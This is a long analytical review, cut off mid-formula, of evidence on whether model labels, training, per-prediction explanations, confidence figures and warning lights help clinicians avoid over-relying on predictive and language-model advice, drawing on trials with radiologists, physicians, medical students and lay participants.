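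The EU's AI Act (2024) also combines disclosure with human oversight. For high-risk systems, which can include AI in medical devices, Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. These duties do not apply yet; the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

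### What clinicians say they want to know

In 2024, Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI specialists in the Netherlands about the information clinicians need. They then showed all the participants the same model described in a model card, a Model Facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, a reporting standard for research papers on prediction models.

Most participants wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. One clinician imagined a model that did not apply during pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, and thought doctors would overlook such exclusions unless told about them. Clinicians also wanted to know when a prediction was good enough to act on. They found the area under the curve hard to apply in practice and preferred figures such as the number of false positives.

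Participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least. But the Model Facts example omitted the size of the training population and the exclusion criteria, which participants considered essential. Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers did not understand the label's performance table.

The AI specialists reported that developers often write the limitations section too vaguely. One said that a developer without much clinical background can't easily judge which limitations are critical. For example, a developer might know that few patients in the training data had received chemotherapy but not realize how the drugs could distort the sepsis score. The specialists recommended that developers and clinicians write the warnings together.

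Participants disagreed about how actively the software should enforce its limits. The specialists thought it safest to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One pointed out that a patient in their sixties may function like someone over 70, so a fixed age limit could exclude patients for whom the prediction would be useful. Clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings because of alert fatigue, and they expected colleagues to ignore or forget disclaimers.

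These participants were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, and 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. The eight who took part all worked in specialized or academic centres and had already used AI tools. Even so, many said that they or their coworkers would not have time to read about a model.

That makes the participants' requests hard to satisfy together, because they asked for more information about training data and performance than the shortest label contained. They proposed a layered design, with a summary on the screen and details available on request. Participants said what they wanted while looking at sample labels, and nobody used a label while treating a patient, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would open the details or remember the summary.

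### The committee and the bedside

A hospital committee that oversees AI tools and a doctor treating a patient need different information from a model's label. The committee decides whether to introduce the model, where to set its threshold and how to train staff. It has time to review all 31 source attributes and ask the developer about the blank ones. A doctor who sees a reassuring score for a feverish patient on chemotherapy needs only the label's line about cancer treatment while looking at the score.

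HTI-1 serves the committee better than the clinician. Digital Health Insights describes the rule's purpose as helping health care providers understand AI tools before they introduce them. If HTI-5 takes effect, committees would probably be the first to notice the loss of the labels, while clinicians who never had access to the labels would see no difference on their screens.

Information that reaches only the committee can still protect patients, for instance if the committee has the software withhold scores for patients receiving cancer treatment. But if the committee relies on doctors to interpret the scores with care, listing the limitation on the label helps only once they read it. The hospital can have a complete label, and minutes showing that the committee discussed the limitation, while the doctors making the decisions don't know about it.

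To find out how many clinicians the information reaches, a hospital could log who opens the label and compare them with the clinicians who receive the model's alerts. Counting only the number of openings could mislead. If three committee members accounted for 30 of the 40 openings in a month, at most ten ward clinicians opened the label, or 2.5% of the clinicians in a hospital where 400 receive the alerts.

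Clinicians may open a label without reading it, so the hospital could also question a random sample of them, without notice, during an ordinary shift. It could ask which patients the sepsis score works poorly for and what they would do if one of those patients had a low score.

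## Does telling clinicians in advance about a model's limits change their decisions?

Researchers could answer this question directly by telling some clinicians about a specific weakness of a predictive model, telling others nothing, and comparing their decisions. We know of no such experiment, although one may exist. In the closest studies, clinicians got only a general lesson about AI, every clinician got the same training, or the people who learned about specific weaknesses were not clinicians.

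The missing experiment would be easy to run as a vignette study. Doctors could use a sepsis score to assess 40 written cases, half of them about patients receiving cancer treatment. Before starting, a random half of the doctors would read that the score is less reliable for those patients. The researchers would then compare over-reliance and under-reliance on the score between the two groups, separately for patients who were and were not receiving cancer treatment.

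Asking clinicians what they would do is easier but less informative. *Nteasee* (2024), a study of views on AI for health in Africa, asked clinicians to imagine diagnostic software with excellent performance and three known limitations, including worse performance for African Americans, and to choose the limitation that would most affect their decision to use it. Such answers may not match what clinicians do, as the radiologists' ratings of AI advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed.

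*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* randomized physicians to read a shorter or a more detailed description of a decision support tool, but more detail about a tool isn't the same as a statement of where it fails. The protocol for this line of work, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, notes that physicians in earlier studies said they preferred more explainable tools, but that explainability had no demonstrated effect on their clinical decisions overall.

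### A video and a tutorial for radiologists

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested a short briefing with 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist rated both breasts on 15 mammograms and could click to see a suggested rating presented as an AI's. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. Before starting, some radiologists watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls and limitations of AI in diagnosis. Others watched a video about its potential, one that covered both, or no video.

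Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between these four groups. Across these and three more groups used to test explanations, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

The experts in the video talked about AI in general, so a radiologist who watched it still couldn't tell which of the 30 suggestions to doubt. That could explain why the video made no detectable difference. A more specific warning might have worked better.

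The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If the seven groups were about the same size, each had 13 radiologists, who together made about 105 ratings with a wrong suggestion. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is then about 12 percentage points, or more if each radiologist's ratings tend to be similar, so a ten-point reduction in over-reliance from the video could easily have gone undetected.

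The researchers' measure of error may also have hidden an effect. In a comparison of radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the paper gives average errors of 0.05 and 0.06 points on the rating scale. Since 36% of all ratings were wrong by at least a point, the averages can be that small only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. The wrong suggestions were split equally between too high and too low. If the researchers used the same average to compare the video groups, one group could have followed far fewer wrong suggestions than another and still had a similar average.

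Even a video that made the radiologists more sceptical might not have helped them. They were right in 64% of their ratings, compared with 73% for the AI, and when they disagreed with a suggestion they were wrong 70% of the time. If they had disagreed more often without getting better at judging when to disagree, their accuracy would probably have fallen.

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, gave 20 Dutch radiologists a tutorial on the tool they were about to use, which detects lung nodules on CT scans. The tutorial used three scans to explain what the tool could do and its common pitfalls. These scans showed obvious cancers, harmless spots the tool had marked, and nodules it had missed. Half of the radiologists also answered questions about the tool and received feedback.

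The radiologists learned from the tutorial, and their average score on an 11-question test about the tool's abilities and limits rose from 5.7 to 8.6. An answer of "I do not know" counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from radiologists who had been unsure and had just heard the answer. Scores did not rise further after they had used the tool on seven scans, which suggests that brief use is a poor substitute for being told. They took the tests in the same session, so the results can't show what they would have remembered a month later.

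It is less clear whether this knowledge changed any decisions. The radiologists who answered questions used the tool's advice about as much as those who didn't, but everyone had a tutorial, so there was no group without one to compare them with.

The tutorial also had little over-reliance to prevent. The radiologists assessed each scan on their own before seeing the tool's output, and then changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments. Seven of those changes corrected wrong advice, and one made correct advice wrong. A tutorial might matter more when clinicians see the tool's output from the start.

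### Twenty hours of training

A large problem remains even after longer training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what these models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically.

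Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

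| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound recommendations. If both groups scored equally on those, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points on the reasoning score. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who never looked at a wrong recommendation can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

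The trial can't show whether training works, because every participant was trained. It compares wrong advice with right advice among trained doctors. If untrained doctors would also have lost 14 points, the course did nothing to protect against wrong advice, but if they would have lost 28, it halved the loss. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between advice with errors and advice without them.

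The trial does show that hospitals can't treat a course like this one as sufficient protection. Few hospitals could give every doctor 20 hours of training on AI, and a session on a single sepsis model would be far shorter. But the course was general, so it could teach doctors that ChatGPT makes plausible mistakes, but not which three cases contained them. A hospital that knows its model does badly in cancer patients can warn doctors about those patients specifically.

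*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, suggests that trained doctors also leave good advice unused. Among the 58 who completed it, those with access to a language model averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some of that gap may reflect the scoring, since a model can easily write out every supporting and opposing factor that earns credit. Still, a doctor who had adopted all of the model's good answers would have scored higher. This trial had no untrained group either, so it can't show whether the training made doctors too cautious or they would have ignored the advice anyway.

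Medical schools have begun to teach AI's limits earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then did diagnostic exercises with a chatbot. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, this design has the same gap.

### Telling people where the model fails

The best evidence for giving specific information comes from a study of lay people, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They assigned 25 people to each combination of three tasks and three conditions, and later excluded a few who failed an attention check or did no better than guessing.

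The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images and identify birds. Some participants worked without AI. Others saw answers from an AI they believed was 90% accurate. A third group saw the same answers along with "behavior descriptions", which state how well an AI performs on a particular subgroup.

Each person classified 30 items. The simulated AI was right about 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 from two subgroups where it often erred. In the bird task, one of these subgroups was red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. With each of these ten items, participants in the third group also saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

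| Task | Overall gain from AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | Overall gain compared with AI alone | Where accuracy was higher than without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points | Not significant | Ordinary reviews |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points | Not significant | Ordinary birds |
| Satellite images | Not significant | Not significant | Ordinary images, by 1 to 10 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the gains at their midpoints are about 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds. These gains combine the effects of the AI and the descriptions. A hospital that already uses a model needs to know what the descriptions add, which means comparing AI plus descriptions with AI alone. That comparison showed no significant overall gain on any task, but with about 23 people left in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

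The descriptions did help with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people who had no AI, but people who also saw the description did not. The AI mostly confused the two woodpeckers with each other, so someone who knew this could guess both that its answer was wrong and what the right one was.

The fake reviews show that even a blunt warning can be hard to use. In one subgroup, reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was wrong about four of the five. Since there were only two possible answers, people could have got those four right by always reversing the AI's answer in that subgroup. Yet the descriptions brought no significant improvement on either weak subgroup. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the descriptions didn't give people enough information to act on.

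The warning could add little in the satellite task because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so they could recognize most of the images whatever the AI suggested. Warning specialists about something they would notice anyway may add just as little.

Cabrera and colleagues expected the descriptions to help mainly on the weak subgroups, but they attribute part of the benefit to the ordinary items. They argue that people who learn where an AI is weak rely on it more elsewhere. This could help a hospital, because warning doctors that a model is less reliable for cancer patients might make them more willing to trust its correct scores for everyone else. The evidence for greater reliance is thin, however. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI beat unaided people by 10 to 31 points when they also had the descriptions and by 3 to 24 points when they didn't. These intervals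 overlap so much that the descriptions may have added nothing here.

People also needed practice using the descriptions. In the review task, those who saw descriptions started out about as accurate as those with the AI alone and improved over the 30 items. Each participant saw ten affected items in about 15 minutes, but a doctor who sees one patient on chemotherapy a week would take more than two months to see ten.

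The experiment showed each description beside the item it concerned, so it did not strictly test advance notice. A warning given in an email or training session would probably have a smaller effect, because clinicians would have to remember it and apply it themselves.

### A stated accuracy rate for doctors

There is no known replication with clinicians. The closest recent trial is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and three other AI models' rating of each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of doctors who saw only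 the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the only trial here in which clinicians who received a figure for a tool's accuracy did better than clinicians who hadn't. But they always received the figure together with the case-by-case ratings, so the trial can't separate their effects. The ratings seem more likely to have caused the improvement, because only they distinguished sound recommendations from flawed ones. The benchmark figure was the same for all six cases and, if high, could even have encouraged doctors to follow the three wrong recommendations. A third group that saw only the benchmark figure would have shown its effect on its own.

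### When people learn only that an AI makes mistakes

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, also asked lay people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. They had participants practise finding the AI's mistakes instead of telling them where it failed, hoping this would help them better judge its advice.

The 234 participants first judged ten reviews, recording their own answer before seeing the AI's. Most then worked through eight practice reviews, where they decided whether the AI was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight without feedback. Everyone then judged ten more reviews. The AI was correct on eight of the ten reviews in each set, but on only about half of the practice reviews.

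Among those who had practised, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before the practice and 30% afterwards. They also became no better at resisting wrong advice. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards.

He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to rely on it too little, but their own tests give this only limited support. A follow-up test found that the fall in accuracy was significant but the changes in reliance were not. No outcome changed significantly more in the practice groups than in the control group. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The safer conclusion is that an intensive exercise, with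 feedback on every mistake, brought no measurable improvement.

The participants also underestimated the AI from the beginning. Before practising, they estimated that it had been right about six of the first ten reviews, when it had been right about eight. Practice with an AI that failed half the time was unlikely to correct that. Reliance fell most among those who saw the AI's worst performances first. Their rate of switching to correct advice dropped from 43% to 29%, although the order made no significant difference overall.

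The same thing could happen in a hospital, because trainers tend to choose memorable cases. A session on the sepsis model might present three cancer patients whose infections it missed and none whose infections it caught. Staff would learn that the model can miss infections in cancer patients, but could easily conclude that it usually does. Giving the error rate alongside the cases, or choosing cases in realistic proportions, would reduce this risk. Nobody seems to have tested whether either improves clinicians' decisions.

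### When a lower accuracy should change the decision

Many known limitations are milder than the weaknesses that Cabrera and colleagues simulated. Their AI was wrong about seven of ten items in the weak subgroups, so people were usually right to reject its answers there. A medical model might be 90% accurate overall and 70% accurate in one group, the figures *Nteasee* used in a question for clinicians. A clinician who rejects every prediction for that group will reject a correct one seven times out of ten.

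The useful question for the clinician is whom to believe when they and the model disagree. Suppose the answer is either yes or no, the model is right with probability *m*, the clinician is right with probability *c*, and neither tends to make the other's mistakes. If each is as accurate on yes cases as on no cases, then when they disagree the chance that the model is right is

*m*(1 − *c*) / [*m*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *m*)].

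The numerator is the chance that the model is right and the clinician wrong, and the denominator adds the chance of the reverse.

| Model's accuracy in this group | Clinician's accuracy without the model | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 65% | 83% |
| 70% | 75% | 44% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |

A clinician who is right 75% of the time should side with the model when it is 90% accurate and with their own judgement when it is 70% accurate, so a warning about the lower accuracy would change what they should do. A clinician who is right 65% of the time should side with the model in both cases, and would make more mistakes than before if the warning led them to trust themselves instead.

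The warning is therefore useful only to someone who also has a fair idea of their own accuracy in the same patients. Clinicians rarely have that, because they often never learn how a case turned out. The lay people in He and colleagues' experiment misjudged their own accuracy. They thought they had answered more reviews correctly with the AI's help than the AI had on its own, but they had answered fewer.

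Whatever makes a model less accurate for some patients can also make those patients harder for clinicians to diagnose. A blood count altered by chemotherapy may mislead both the sepsis model and a doctor. A doctor who is right 75% of the time in general may be right only 65% of the time for patients receiving chemotherapy, and would then do better to keep following a model that is 70% accurate for them.

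This calculation leaves out getting more information, the option that matters most in practice. A doctor who doubts a low sepsis score can examine the patient again or order a blood culture. None of the experiments above let participants do anything comparable. An experiment that did might show that a warning helps because it prompts another test, even if clinicians are no better at guessing when the model is wrong. It would also have to count the unnecessary tests that the warning prompts.

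### What drug warnings suggest

Doctors received drug warnings about particular groups of patients long before they received similar warnings about models. When a medicine proves dangerous, the FDA can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and manufacturers often write to doctors as well. Two well-known cases went wrong in opposite ways.

In 1998, the FDA strengthened its warnings about cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. The warning was specific and the recommended action was clear, but doctors went on prescribing the drug to many of the patients it covered. Cisapride left general sale in the US two years later.

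In 2004, the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants because they increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in some children and adolescents. Prescribing fell among young people and also among adults, whom the warning did not cover at the time. Heavy press coverage makes it hard to say how much of the change was due to the label, and researchers still dispute whether it helped or harmed patients.

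Both cases are imperfect guides to warnings about predictive models. A doctor who heeds a drug warning can often prescribe something else, but a doctor who doubts a sepsis score may have no better score to use. A letter about a hospital's software will also attract far less attention than a national scare about antidepressants, so doctors are more likely to overlook it but less likely to be alarmed by it.

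The antidepressant case is still a reason for a hospital to check whether its warning affects patients it doesn't name. After telling staff that the sepsis score is unreliable during cancer treatment, the hospital could compare how often they respond to high scores in all other patients before and after the announcement. If that rate falls while the model's accuracy in those patients stays the same, the warning may have done more harm than good, because they far outnumber the patients being treated for cancer.

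## Do warnings and explanations attached to each prediction work better?

The best-known test of explanations shown with individual predictions is a vignette study that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the study, 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy slightly, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

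About half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, an X-ray highlighting the areas that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, these areas covered irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan. A clinician could have noticed this and ignored the prediction. But accuracy fell by 9.1 points among those who saw explanations, about two points less than among those who didn't, and the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is wide enough that the explanations could have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse.

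To discover the bias from the highlighting, a participant had to see that the colour lay on bone, remember that thin bones are a sign of age, suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut, and conclude that this particular prediction was unreliable. Ribs overlap the lungs on an X-ray, so a coloured patch over a rib is easy to mistake for one over the lung. The study did not test a sentence saying that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80, which would have spared clinicians these steps.

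Explanations of this kind have also added little when the model was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and a highlighted image. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the highlighting was added, but the second increase was not significant. An average like this can hide opposite effects, because an explanation might improve accuracy when the prediction is right and reduce it when the prediction is wrong.

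### Explanations for right and wrong advice

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 written cases with five possible answers and assigned a probability to each answer before and after seeing advice from ChatGPT-4o. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw a written explanation. The researchers paid students according to how accurate their probabilities were.

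The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct answer after seeing the advice.

| ChatGPT's advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

These figures come from the latest dated version, from December 9, 2025. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the same paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports changes of +4.3 and −4.6 points. The draft also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but its other figures imply only 1.9, so the December version is safer to use.

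The proposed cause is that ChatGPT writes equally fluent explanations whether its advice is right or wrong, and readers treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. In the paper's model, an explanation multiplies the odds that a reader gives to the recommended answer by *e*^(*λq*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and *λ* is how easily explanations sway the reader. If that factor is 2, a student who would have given the recommended answer a 60% probability gives it 75%. Because *q* is on average the same for right and wrong advice, explanations sway readers equally toward both.

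Explanations did the most harm to students who had started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. These students gave the correct answer a probability of 21.3% with an explanation and 35.7% without one. Explanations helped students who had started with a wrong answer and received right advice by about as much. They gave the correct answer a probability of 88.4% with an explanation and 74.6% without one.

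The estimate of harm depends on very few cases. Every student saw the same 15 cases, and the number of decisions in each category implies that ChatGPT was wrong on only four of them. Four other errors with less plausible explanations might have done less harm. The students also mostly followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, so adding one could not lower their accuracy much further.

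Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. If *m* is the model's accuracy and the two effects stay the same, the net change in percentage points is

*m* × 6.3 − (1 − *m*) × 4.9.

| Model's accuracy | Gain when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 | 0.5 | +5.2 points |
| 75% | 4.7 | 1.2 | +3.5 points |

The net change is zero when the model is about 44% accurate. A sepsis model that is right about three in four patients receiving cancer treatment is well above that threshold. By this calculation, an explanation would improve decisions even for those patients, unless a new error were nearly four times as serious as a prevented one. But all of the improvement would come from patients whose scores were already right. Clinicians would become less likely to catch wrong scores, which are the reason for having a control.

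The benefit of correct explanations is also less certain than the harm from misleading ones. In a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). If correct explanations really have no benefit, no level of model accuracy can offset the harm from misleading ones.

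### Readers who can check the explanation

An explanation can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students, who each analysed 80 chest X-rays with one of three types of explanation or none. Explanations improved performance when they were as correct as the prediction they accompanied. Inaccurate explanations of correct predictions made performance worse, and accurate explanations of wrong predictions led participants to agree with the error.

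Suppose an explanation correctly points out fluid at the base of a lung, but the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who looks for the fluid and finds it may feel that this confirms the diagnosis. Asking developers for more accurate explanations would therefore not be enough to protect clinicians from wrong predictions.

Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against misleading explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with primary care physicians identifying skin conditions with AI help. Explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice, and the protection increased with clinical experience. When the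 AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

The students in Wuhan may therefore have been easier to persuade than senior doctors would be. Even if explanations mislead senior doctors less often, they are a good safeguard only if they also help those doctors find more errors. A physician can also compare an explanation of a rash with the rash itself, but a clinician who reads that a sepsis score is low "because the heart rate is normal" can't directly check whether the patient has sepsis.

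*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* came closer to that situation. Physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and the patient's data, while an experimenter played the nurse. They prescribed fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, then saw a safe or an unsafe AI recommendation with an explanation. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, which suggests they noticed something odd. But they paid no more attention to the explanations of unsafe recommendations than to those of safe ones, so they didn't seem to use them to resolve their doubts. Only 19 physicians took part, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

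### Trust and better decisions

Many studies of explanations measure whether clinicians like or trust them. But an explanation can make clinicians trust a tool more and rely more on its output without improving their decisions.

Two studies in the imaging review asked people to rate explanations, but the ratings don't establish that the explanations improve diagnoses. In one, 97 clinicians rated highlighted images as understandable and trustworthy but made no diagnoses. In the other, 118 people who were not medical experts gave the highest ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction to explanations that showed how an image would have to change to alter the prediction. Both studies were among only eight, fewer than one in six, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

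A gain in accuracy may not show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, to keep the study short. When all the advice is correct, any explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise accuracy, even if it would also make wrong advice more convincing.

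Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student believed ChatGPT to be from how far the student's probabilities moved. Students who saw an explanation behaved as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Its actual accuracy was 73%. Students who saw no explanation also trusted it too much (84% and 76%), so explanations increased that excess trust by three or four percentage points. Explanations also made students more certain of their final answers, including the wrong ones. On a ward, a doctor who feels certain of a wrong answer is less likely to order the test that would reveal the error.

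### Showing the model's confidence

Showing the model's confidence seems better suited to preventing over-reliance, because the clinician can see how uncertain each prediction is. In the Wuhan experiment, half of the students saw a single recommended answer, and the others saw probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another.

| What students saw | Probability given to the correct answer, advice right | Probability given to the correct answer, advice wrong |
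|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities only | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When no explanations were given, showing probabilities instead of a single recommendation reduced the harm from wrong advice by 7.8 points and the benefit of right advice by 3.3 points. Because the advice was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, these effects cancelled out, and average accuracy was about the same (67.7% with probabilities and 68.1% with a single recommendation). If the model were right 90% of the time, the same effects would lower average accuracy by about two points. The probabilities made students more sceptical of the advice in general, but not noticeably better at judging when to doubt it.

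Khanna and colleagues show that explanations took away much of the caution that probabilities had produced. They also conclude that explanations do more harm when they accompany probabilities, because the loss from wrong advice rose from 3.1 to 6.6 points. The standard errors of 2.1 and 2.4 points are too large to support that conclusion, since a difference of 3.5 could easily arise by chance. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation also still did slightly better on wrong advice than those who saw a recommendation and an explanation.

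A confidence figure can help clinicians pick out errors only if it is lower when the model is wrong. ChatGPT's confidence was barely lower when it was wrong. Its high-confidence answers, about half of the total, were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for all answers. *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, similarly reports that in recent benchmark tests, even accurate language models expressed nearly the same confidence in right and wrong answers. This is more serious because Fregosi and colleagues found that users follow stated confidence even when it is misplaced, so a confident error gets less scrutiny than it would with no figure.

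The MIT-led team in that report proposes BODHI, a set of instructions that makes a language model assess its own uncertainty, list missing information and write clarifying questions before it answers a clinician. The team tested it on 200 difficult written scenarios. Such a test can show whether the answers express more doubt, but a trial with clinicians would be needed to show whether the doubt appears in the right cases and changes what clinicians do.

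A sepsis risk score of 15 from a predictive model means a low probability of sepsis, but it doesn't show whether the model was trained on enough similar patients for that probability to be reliable. A patient on chemotherapy and a healthy patient with a sprained ankle could both score 15, even if the score is less reliable for one of them. The clinician would need a separate measure of how far to trust each score.

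### A traffic light for each recommendation

The clearest positive result for any warning on individual predictions comes from an unreviewed trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians worked through six cases, three of them with flawed advice. Showing them ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each recommendation raised their reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points.

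According to the trial's registry record, when a physician opened the advice panel, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets appeared at the top. Below it, next to the advice, was a colour based on three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so only two of the ratings came from a different model.

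| Colour | Average confidence of the three models | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Examine the advice with particular care |
| Orange | Above the benchmark accuracy but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | Usual safety warning still applies |

If the benchmark accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% would average 75% and turn the light red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% would average 90% and turn it orange. A green light required complete confidence from all three models.

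Physicians always saw the two cues together, so a hospital that copied only the easy part, a line with the model's average accuracy, could not expect the same result. The colours also depended on the benchmark, which set the threshold for red.

The abstract reports only the difference in overall scores, not separate results for cases with flawed and sound advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But scores could also have risen by 20 points on the flawed cases and fallen by about five on the sound ones, if some orange or red lights made physicians doubt good advice. The researchers plan to release the participants' data when a journal publishes the paper, so others should then be able to calculate both effects.

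The cues probably didn't eliminate the harm from flawed advice. In the same group's earlier trial, flawed advice in three of six cases lowered scores by 14.0 points. If the two trials are comparable, which is doubtful because they used different versions of ChatGPT, the cues offset only about half of such a loss.

The traffic light also had an easier task than it would have in a hospital, because the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations instead of using mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. Another language model may easily spot an inserted error that contradicts the rest of the case. A model's own errors are harder to detect this way, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, and three models that make the same mistake will all express confidence in it. A hospital would have to test the traffic light on real errors before relying on it.

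For a sepsis score, the equivalent would be a second model that checks the first. If both were trained mostly on data from patients not on chemotherapy, a blood count altered by chemotherapy could cause errors in both. The light would then stay green for patients on chemotherapy, even though they most needed a warning.

### What a standing disclaimer leaves out

Many AI products show a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" with every output. It is true, but it gives no help in choosing which outputs to doubt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the reason precise:

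odds that the prediction is wrong, given the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio.

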